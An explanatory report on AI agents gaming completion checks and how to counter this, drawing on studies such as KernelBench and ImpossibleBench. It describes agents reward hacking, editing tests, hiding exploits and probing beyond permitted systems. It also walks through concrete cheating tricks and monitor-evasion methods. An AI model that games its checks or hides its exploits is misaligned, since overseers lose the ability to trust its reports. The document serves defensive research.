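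When the product is a program, the verifier has to run the agent's code even if it is otherwise separated from the agent. On KernelBench, it does this to measure the program's speed. Separation and hardening reduced Opus 5's attack success rate there from 93.1% to zero when it could not see the verifier, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could. The June paper's fall to 0% on KernelBench is therefore weak evidence about attackers who can read the check, since its test attackers could not.

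### Reading the state of the world

A check that reads only the transcript, like the one in Claude Code's /goal command, can pass work that the agent only claims to have done. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes verifiers for tasks that have none. Under one of the system's rules, if comparing a database before and after the work can settle whether the agent being checked met a requirement, that comparison overrides anything in the conversation.

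In one simulated banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. The researchers took a successful run and removed the step that recorded the verification in the database. A verifier written without the rule still passed the run, because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas verifier looked for the record, found none and rejected the run.

How much this rule helps in general is less clear. Zhang and colleagues score agreement with the benchmark's official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the customer-service benchmark, Veritas scored 0.79 with the instructions that contain the rule and 0.73 without them. Two runs of the same setup with another agent differed by 0.08, so the 0.06 gap could be noise.

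The state of the world can mislead a verifier too. In the banking task, the agent itself records the verification, so a dishonest agent could record one that never took place. A state comparison also fails when the right response is to change nothing. Zhang and colleagues found 24 such tasks among the 146 in the customer-service benchmark, and an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of them.

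Some work leaves no visible trace. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no verifier in the container could distinguish the two, and that such a task needs different infrastructure.

### Fresh challenges against old recordings

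A verifier that reads the state of the world usually depends on sensors, and an attacker can replay old readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Sinopoli, in *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, compares this to intruders who record a security video and play it back while they work. The engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence for industrial control systems:

1. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, for example by opening a valve slightly more or less than it needs to.
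2. A model of the plant predicts how the sensor readings should respond.
3. A detector measures the gap between the prediction and the readings.
4. An old recording reflects the old random signal, so during a replay the gap grows.

Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the mathematics. In the simplest case there is one control and one sensor, and a unit change in the command changes the reading by one unit. Let *s* be the normal variance of the gap, *q* the variance of the random signal, and *a* the factor by which a mismatch shrinks at each step, between 0 and 1. The detector squares the gap and divides it by *s*. The result averages

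normal operation: 1

replay: 1 + 2*q* ÷ (*s* × (1 − *a*²))

With *s* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, the average during a replay is 1.8. With no random signal, *q* is 0 and both averages are 1, so in the long run the detector raises no more alarms during a replay than on an ordinary day. (If a mismatch would grow over time, the detector catches the replay without any random signal.)

The random signal makes the plant run slightly worse. This loss and the rise in the detector's average are both proportional to *q*. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes this as giving up control performance for a better chance of detection. An operator can accept slower detection instead.

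A completion check can avoid most of this burden because it needs the random signal only briefly. Suppose a lamp in locker 14 is randomly on or off at each of 20 steps. The test takes a few seconds, and an old recording would match the pattern about once in a million tries. The lamp's controller has to choose the pattern at the last moment and keep it from the robot until then.

The same idea works in software. On one KernelBench task, the agent had to write a fast program for averaging a large table of numbers. One fake gave correct answers during the correctness test and zeros during the timed runs. The fixer then made the verifier check the timed answers too. Because every timed run used the same numbers, the next fake computed the answer once and stored it. After the fixer supplied fresh numbers for each run, the hacker's next three attempts failed.

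A fresh response proves only that someone answered just now. *MoSign* (2026), a system that identifies virtual reality users by a hidden signal in their movements, rejected every recording replayed outside a window of about ten seconds. Neither it nor any other scheme of this kind protects against a live relay, in which a thief could watch the lamp and shine a torch on the photograph in time with it.

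An attacker who sees the random signal and knows how the plant responds could compute convincing false readings. Liu and colleagues cite later work showing that Mo and Sinopoli's method misses a more capable class of attacker. The method also needs a good model of how the plant responds. According to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), engineers understand the design well for linear systems, where responses are proportional to commands, but have trouble extending it to nonlinear ones.

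### Hiding the tests

The difference between Opus 5's 12.1% and 63.1% suggests that secrecy helps, because an agent that can't see a test has to guess what will pass. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, which scores an agent by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. A hacker that had read the code realised it could slow down the reference program, and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never tried this in 49 attempts without access to the code.

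*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that during training, the team's coding model tailored its work to the visible tests in 30% of runs. Those runs passed the final verifier 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. The tailoring may not have caused the whole difference, because harder tasks may have led to both more tailoring and fewer passes.

Secrecy protects a fixed test only weakly, however. The models in the June audit had not seen the checks either, and they still faked 323 of them, often with tricks that would work on many tests. Once the code of a fixed test leaks, the designer can't make it secret again. An agent that works in a loop also learns something each time the check rejects its work. Each verdict reveals at most one bit, but twenty verdicts could in principle distinguish a million possibilities. The attackers in the June paper's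 final tests got no such feedback.

A designer can partly solve this problem by keeping the procedure fixed and drawing the test cases at random each time, as the KernelBench repair did. An agent that has read the procedure still doesn't know which cases it will face.

Hidden tests also make honest work harder. A robot that doesn't know how far into the locker the parcel must go may stop a centimetre short.

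### Several checks

Suppose three checks have to agree, and a fake gets past each of them 10% of the time. If the checks fail independently, a fake gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the checks share a weakness that lets a fake past all three in 5% of cases, and that in the other 95% they fail independently at the old rate. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

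or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth check with the same weakness would only lower it to about 5.0%.

Requiring agreement also rejects more good work. If each check independently passes good work 98% of the time, all three pass it only 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, of the time. A majority rule avoids this but lets more fakes through:

| Rule | Fakes accepted, independent checks | Fakes accepted, shared weakness | Good work accepted |
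|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 14.5% | 98% |
| Two of three must pass | 2.8% | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| All three must pass | 0.1% | 5.1% | 94% |

Shared weaknesses are common. Most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. A hundred unit tests amount to one check if an agent can replace the program that runs them all. Two model judges may also share a weakness, such as a tendency to accept confident claims.

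The calculation also treats the 5% as random, but an attacker who knows about the shared weakness will target it every time. So using different kinds of checks matters more than using many checks.

### People who look afterwards

A person can open the locker and notice that the parcel belongs to someone else, even if no test checks for that. The Qwen team compares verifiers by whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wanted, and withstand attempts to exploit them. The team judges that tests cover too little of what the user wanted and model judges are too easy to exploit. Expert review reflects what the user wanted and is hard to exploit, but it is too expensive to use on every job.

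Auditors therefore have to sample. If they inspect a random 5% of deliveries and always recognise a fake, a robot that fakes 20 deliveries has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, but one that fakes a single delivery has only a 5% chance. An audit also happens after the robot has stopped, so under the certainty rule someone still has to reset its credence.

Auditors can check how an agent passed, as well as whether it did. The Qwen team used a program to monitor the record of each run for behaviour such as looking up the published solution or altering tests, and removed tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions. On three versions of a coding benchmark, the share of tasks that the model passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures count only the cheating that reviewers could recognise. The record also has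 to be kept where the agent can't edit it. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a model deleted its exploit after using it.

Human reviewers also miss faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, and discarded 68% of them. The benchmark's designers drew 500 tasks from the rest, but a year later another team found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

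### Who checks the checker?

Every check relies on something that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of Veritas's verifiers by comparing them with the official ones. Because the official verifiers could be wrong, the researchers tested them on solutions they knew to be right or wrong. When a verdict surprised them, a person decided whether the solution or the verifier was at fault. In a wider audit, they used a model to look for defects in official verifiers, and they tested that model on a verifier with a planted defect.

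Zhang and colleagues found that on 36 of 106 tasks in one benchmark, the official verifier gave full marks to a correct solution with a piece missing. But their certification still depends on human judgement and on which wrong solutions someone thought to try, so they call it necessary but not sufficient.

The Qwen team also raises a theoretical limit, Rice's theorem. For any non-trivial property of what programs do, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. An engineer can still prove things about a particular program, but the proof relies on the software that checked it and on the statement the engineer chose to prove.

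Even a check that nobody can tamper with will pass the wrong work if it tests for the wrong thing. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to diagnose failing disks. The program ignored the diagnostic data and relied on file names such as "healthy" and "failing". Another agent had to write a script to copy a disk image, but its script just gave the original file a second name. The verifier compared the contents under both names and found them identical. Neither agent had altered the check or forged its result, so running the check on a separate machine would not have helped.

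The designer can tighten the criterion, but this tends to produce missed passes. Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers mostly err by accepting bad work, while verifiers written by models mostly err by rejecting good work. On Terminal Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In the parcel example, the designer could require the camera to read the parcel's barcode. The check would then reject a stranger's parcel, but it would also reject the right one if the robot had put it in with the barcode facing the wall.

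## Can an agent be built that gains nothing by faking the check?

Researchers have designed agents that, in theory, gain nothing by altering their test, deceiving their own senses or corrupting their training feedback. Each design depends on an assumption that may not hold, and an agent that follows the certainty rule can still form a false belief when someone else forges the check. Simpler measures have worked well in some experiments on the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026. Giving one model a way to report a faulty task cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, and in another study adding one sentence ended cheating in all the models tested.

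### Judging the future by today's test

Suppose the robot can edit the camera's software so that an empty locker passes. A robot that is built only to get a pass, under whatever test is in force at the time, will make the edit. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the robot judges every possible future by the current test, so it counts an empty locker as a failure even if the edited software would pass it.

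Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of its own code. The change to the agent's objective is small:

ordinary agent: add up the reward of each future state, scored by the function in force at that time

redesigned agent: add up the reward of each future state, scored by the function in force now

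The designer has to treat the certainty rule the same way. A robot that considers rewriting its code to read "fail" as "pass" must judge the result by the rule it has now, which gives no certainty after a fail.

A robot built like this changes its aim whenever someone changes the test, and it can be designed either to account for future changes when it plans or to ignore them. Suppose the owner wants parcels in locker 15 from tomorrow. A robot that accounts for the change has a reason to stop the owner from updating the test, because by today's test the later deliveries will go to the wrong place. A robot that ignores future changes plans as if it will always follow today's test, so it has no reason to cause or prevent an update. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, where the program at first rewards rocks by mistake, the first version avoids the user and gathers rocks,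 while the second lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds.

The second version is easier to correct, but it has no reason to stop a thief from editing the criterion. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about damage to the test or about being unable to change it.

Both versions assume that the test affects the world only through the agent's behaviour. If the locker room's door opened only for robots whose criterion named locker 14, a robot might edit its criterion just to get in.

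The design also leaves the test's inputs unprotected. The table uses the earlier figures for carrying the parcel and holding up a photograph, and assumes that editing the criterion always works and uses time and battery worth 0.05:

| What the robot scores | Carry the parcel | Edit the criterion | Hold up a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass under the test then in force | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
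| A pass under today's test | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Where it infers the parcel is | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Today's criterion requires only that a parcel be visible, and the photograph satisfies it.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats the written test as evidence of what its user wants. Forging a message from the user wouldn't change what the user wants, so the agent has no reason to do it. Its only reason to influence the user's messages is to make them more informative, although that could include interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how the messages relate to what the user wants, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

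### Scoring the parcel instead of the picture

The last row of the table is the approach that Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed as an answer to the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the state of the world in that model:

utility = sum over possible states of (probability of the state, given everything the agent has done and seen × utility of that state)

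Including the agent's actions is essential, because they show that the robot itself held up the photograph.

Hibbard illustrated the idea with a tiny world of three on-off variables that follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point when it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. He proved that it won't, because it would miss the slips and guess less accurately. He notes that without slips, an agent that had learned the cycle would no longer need to look. The parcel robot has a simpler reason to refuse the photograph, since holding it up uses battery and delivers nothing.

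Hibbard's case rests on two examples, and he acknowledges that they don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about agents whose utility depends only on the underlying state of the world. But they distinguish direct self-deception from a subtler problem, in which an agent still learning which utility function is correct may manipulate the evidence to favour one that is easier to satisfy. For example, a robot unsure whether its owner meant locker 14 or a nearer one might interfere with the signal that would settle the question.

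The approach also requires the designer to define "parcel" and "locker 14" in terms of a model the robot hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, images or other specifications, which an algorithm then matches to structures in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong match could be worse, because if "parcel in the locker" were matched to a parcel-shaped patch in the camera image, the photograph would pass the check again.

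Everitt and colleagues point out that the program that scores the model's beliefs can also misread them. A model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged scoring program would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have reason to resist retraining.

The certainty rule causes a more basic problem, because it deliberately puts a false belief into the model. Hibbard (2013) writes in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that his design needs an accurate model, but that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A robot that believes every pass is true makes a similar mistake about its camera.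 Once it has seen that photographs usually pass, it again gives the photograph at least 0.90.

If the rule instead overwrites the robot's credence only when the check passes, the robot values the photograph at −0.05 beforehand and carries the parcel. Model-based utility thus removes the robot's own reason to fake the check. But a thief can still fool the robot by holding up a photograph, because the check passes and the rule then sets the robot's credence to 1, whatever its model had inferred.

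A robot that foresees this change to its beliefs may delete the rule, so a designer who wants to keep the rule would need the version that ignores future changes. But that version won't take precautions against being wrongly convinced.

### Asking about an action the robot did not take

The third design changes how an agent learns. In ordinary training, an agent takes an action and receives feedback on it, possibly through a channel that the action has corrupted. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the agent takes from the action it receives feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, asks a supervisor about the second, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

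Suppose the robot is equally likely to carry the parcel or to press a button that adds 10 to the supervisor's score for that step. The supervisor would give 1 for carrying and 0 for pressing.

| | Average score for carrying | Average score for pressing | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 | pressing |
| Feedback on a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 | carrying |

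In the second row, the robot presses the button half the time, which adds an average of 5 to both scores. Carrying still scores 1 higher, so corrupting the feedback gives no advantage to the action that corrupted it.

This works only if the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the robot asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because of what they call "self-aggrandizing actions". For example, the robot might edit the feedback program so that only questions about editing receive 10. If it edits half the time and each edit lasts for one step, editing averages 5 and carrying averages 1. Carrying has the higher average only if the robot edits less than one time in ten. If an edit stayed in place, even that rarity would not protect against tampering, because the edit would still be there the next time the robot asked about editing.

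Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
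| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval score already accounts for an action's long-term effects, so the agent can maximise it one step at a time and has no reason to look for chances to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced tampering to close to the 6% rate that occurred even when the agent gained nothing from it.

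The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to get past it by moving each block a little at a time. Decoupled approval required accurate approval, though nobody had to recognise tampering. In these experiments the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would make mistakes. Judging actions that nobody has carried out is also harder.

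Decoupled approval can't replace the completion check. During training, a designer can ask for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, but the check at the end of a job has to evaluate that job. The method could make a robot less likely to learn to hold a photograph up to the camera, but a photograph would still pass the check.

### A way to stop without a pass

All three designs assume an engineer controls how the agent is scored or how it learns. Most users of a language model control neither, but they can change the choices it faces. For example, they can let it report that the task is impossible or ask for help instead of faking the check.

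In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what happens when agents can abort. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so that any pass meant the agent had cheated. The instructions for the harder set told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the program required a fixed number of turns and kept returning the failed results.

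Under those conditions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with directly contradictory tests, and o3 on 49%. The researchers then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention and ended the run immediately. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1 had cheated about half the time, and the option reduced its cheating much less. On the original, solvable tasks, the option reduced performance only slightly.

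This comes closer than the earlier studies to testing whether agents fake a pass in order to stop, because the first condition gave them no honest way to stop early. But the phrase also meant that someone would read the agents' report. They may have cheated less for that reason, or because they wanted to stop and could now do so honestly.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting tool and a written policy against cheating, separately and together. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, in 360 runs per condition:

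| What agents received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One line in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| Both the tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models completely stopped cheating. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models, one of which cheated more than before when it had only the tool or only the policy. The share of problems solved barely changed, so agents weren't using the tool to avoid work. In 70 of the 193 cases of cheating under the four main conditions, the agent had edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution, so these cases were tampering but not false passes in this report's sense.

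An exit doesn't help if agents don't use it. Gomez's agents could always have described the fault in their answer. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but did so in the final answer in only 11.8%. The tool may have worked partly because its instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. In Vaid's experiments, every agent could write ABORT, but cheating spread after agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

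The lack of an exit may have contributed to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Gomez reports that OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns behind its agents' behaviour. The evaluation's 198 tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the total but 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised. Some agents kept hacking for days after finding the correct answer because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it. Reporting to a human could have corrected that belief.

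An exit must also have the right value to the agent. The robot that scores plans by its later credence gives carrying the parcel 0.60 and faking the check with the photograph 0.90. If an honest report of failure is worth less than 0.90, the robot will still fake the check. If it is worth more, the robot will report failure on every job, because that also scores higher than carrying the parcel.

The designer first has to make faking less attractive. If an inspector catches and cancels half of all false passes, the score for faking with the photograph falls to about 0.43. A report worth 0.50 then scores higher than faking but lower than carrying an ordinary parcel. The robot will still give up on any delivery with less than an 80% chance of success, because carrying that parcel would score below 0.50.

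An exit can also be abused. In Gomez's study, 153 of 154 reports named the real fault, but the agents worked alone and had little to gain by lying. Gomez cites other research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. A thief could also abuse the exit by jamming the locker door until the robot declared the job impossible.

### The dispute over the Ralph plugin

Anthropic's Ralph plugin gives an honest agent no way to end its loop if the task can't be done. The instruction quoted in *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* forbids a false completion promise even if Claude believes it is stuck or has been running too long. The loop continues "until the promise is GENUINELY TRUE", so the agent can only wait for the user to step in or for the limit on rounds, if there is one.

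The post's author objects mainly to how the model is treated. He or she finds the idea of endless work on an unsatisfiable request terrifying, and argues that Anthropic should honour its public commitments to Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to the wording every time the author asked, but the author's sample prompt invited that answer by asking Claude to look for welfare concerns. Claude was willing to redesign the plugin to do the same job with more trust and freedom. The author filed a request for Anthropic to change the wording.

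There is a reasonable case for a strict instruction, because agents often stop too early, and an agent that can declare itself stuck may do so at the first difficulty. In the comments, the author describes using loops for jobs with a clear measure of success, such as upgrading a software package and fixing bugs until the build works. But a clear measure doesn't guarantee that success is possible. VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name* describes users managing autonomous "night shifts", when nobody may be awake to notice that a task is impossible.

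The ImpossibleBench results suggest a practical objection that doesn't depend on the model's welfare. Repeated attempts with feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average, but also raised cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes the mechanism as persistence, where an agent keeps going after it runs out of legitimate options and starts looking for a loophole. The Ralph plugin encourages that persistence and relies on an instruction to prevent the easiest loophole, which is to write the promise anyway.

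A second agreed phrase, such as BLOCKED, could end the loop and record a failure while keeping the ban on false promises. Anthropic's /goal command already has such an exit, the "impossible" verdict. However, the second model sees only the transcript, so it could wrongly accept Claude's account of why the task can't be done.

### Telling agents what to do about a bad test

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, especially if they tell the agent what to do instead. On the simpler ImpossibleBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts that all forbade changing the tests. The loosest told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape their code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The effect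 was much smaller on the harder tasks, where a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found an even larger effect with newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They prompted agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

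| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 |

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence telling agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting it was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 runs.

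Some of the earlier cheating was therefore probably a response to conflicting instructions, but the agents had mostly understood the conflict. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all 467 cheating runs and agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself produced 103 of the 467. In 34% of all the runs, the agent described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Only 30% of the final reports clearly explained the conflict to the user. Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of its 83 cases, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

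Whether a model said it would cheat was a poor guide to whether it did. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of the coding runs. Telling agents that a human would review every file change reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but made little or no difference to the other three models that cheated.

The one-sentence fix worked on small tasks where the contradiction was easy to see. Some of the faults in Gomez's problems appeared only in hidden tests, so agents could discover them only by working out the mathematics themselves. That may be one reason a single line against cheating helped much less there, since an instruction about what to do with a bad test works only if the agent notices the test is bad.

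### Training that doesn't reward unearned passes

Instructions act on habits a model already has. Gomez reports that, during one training run, the model behind the Hugging Face break-in tried more and more often to probe systems outside the permitted area, and earned reward for doing so. Removing that reward is more direct than telling the finished model not to seek it. For example, detected cheating fell steeply when the Qwen team monitored training runs and removed faulty tasks.

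Monitoring can also train an agent to tamper in ways that escape detection, as Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector did. If the penalty depends on detection, tampering that the detector misses still earns the full reward.

OpenAI has proposed training graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The graders would need to know which tasks are broken, or agents could earn the reward by calling every hard task impossible. ImpossibleBench created tasks with known faults by using a language model to alter the tests, and on the harder set it confirmed that the original correct solution no longer passed. These tasks were built to measure cheating, but a trainer could mix similar ones with solvable tasks and reward a report of failure only when the task is known to be broken.

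This would also help in deciding how much an exit should be worth, because a false report would earn nothing. However, an agent might learn to recognise artificially altered tests and still cheat when it meets an ordinary mistake. A trainer could check for this by testing the agent on faults that human programmers made by accident.
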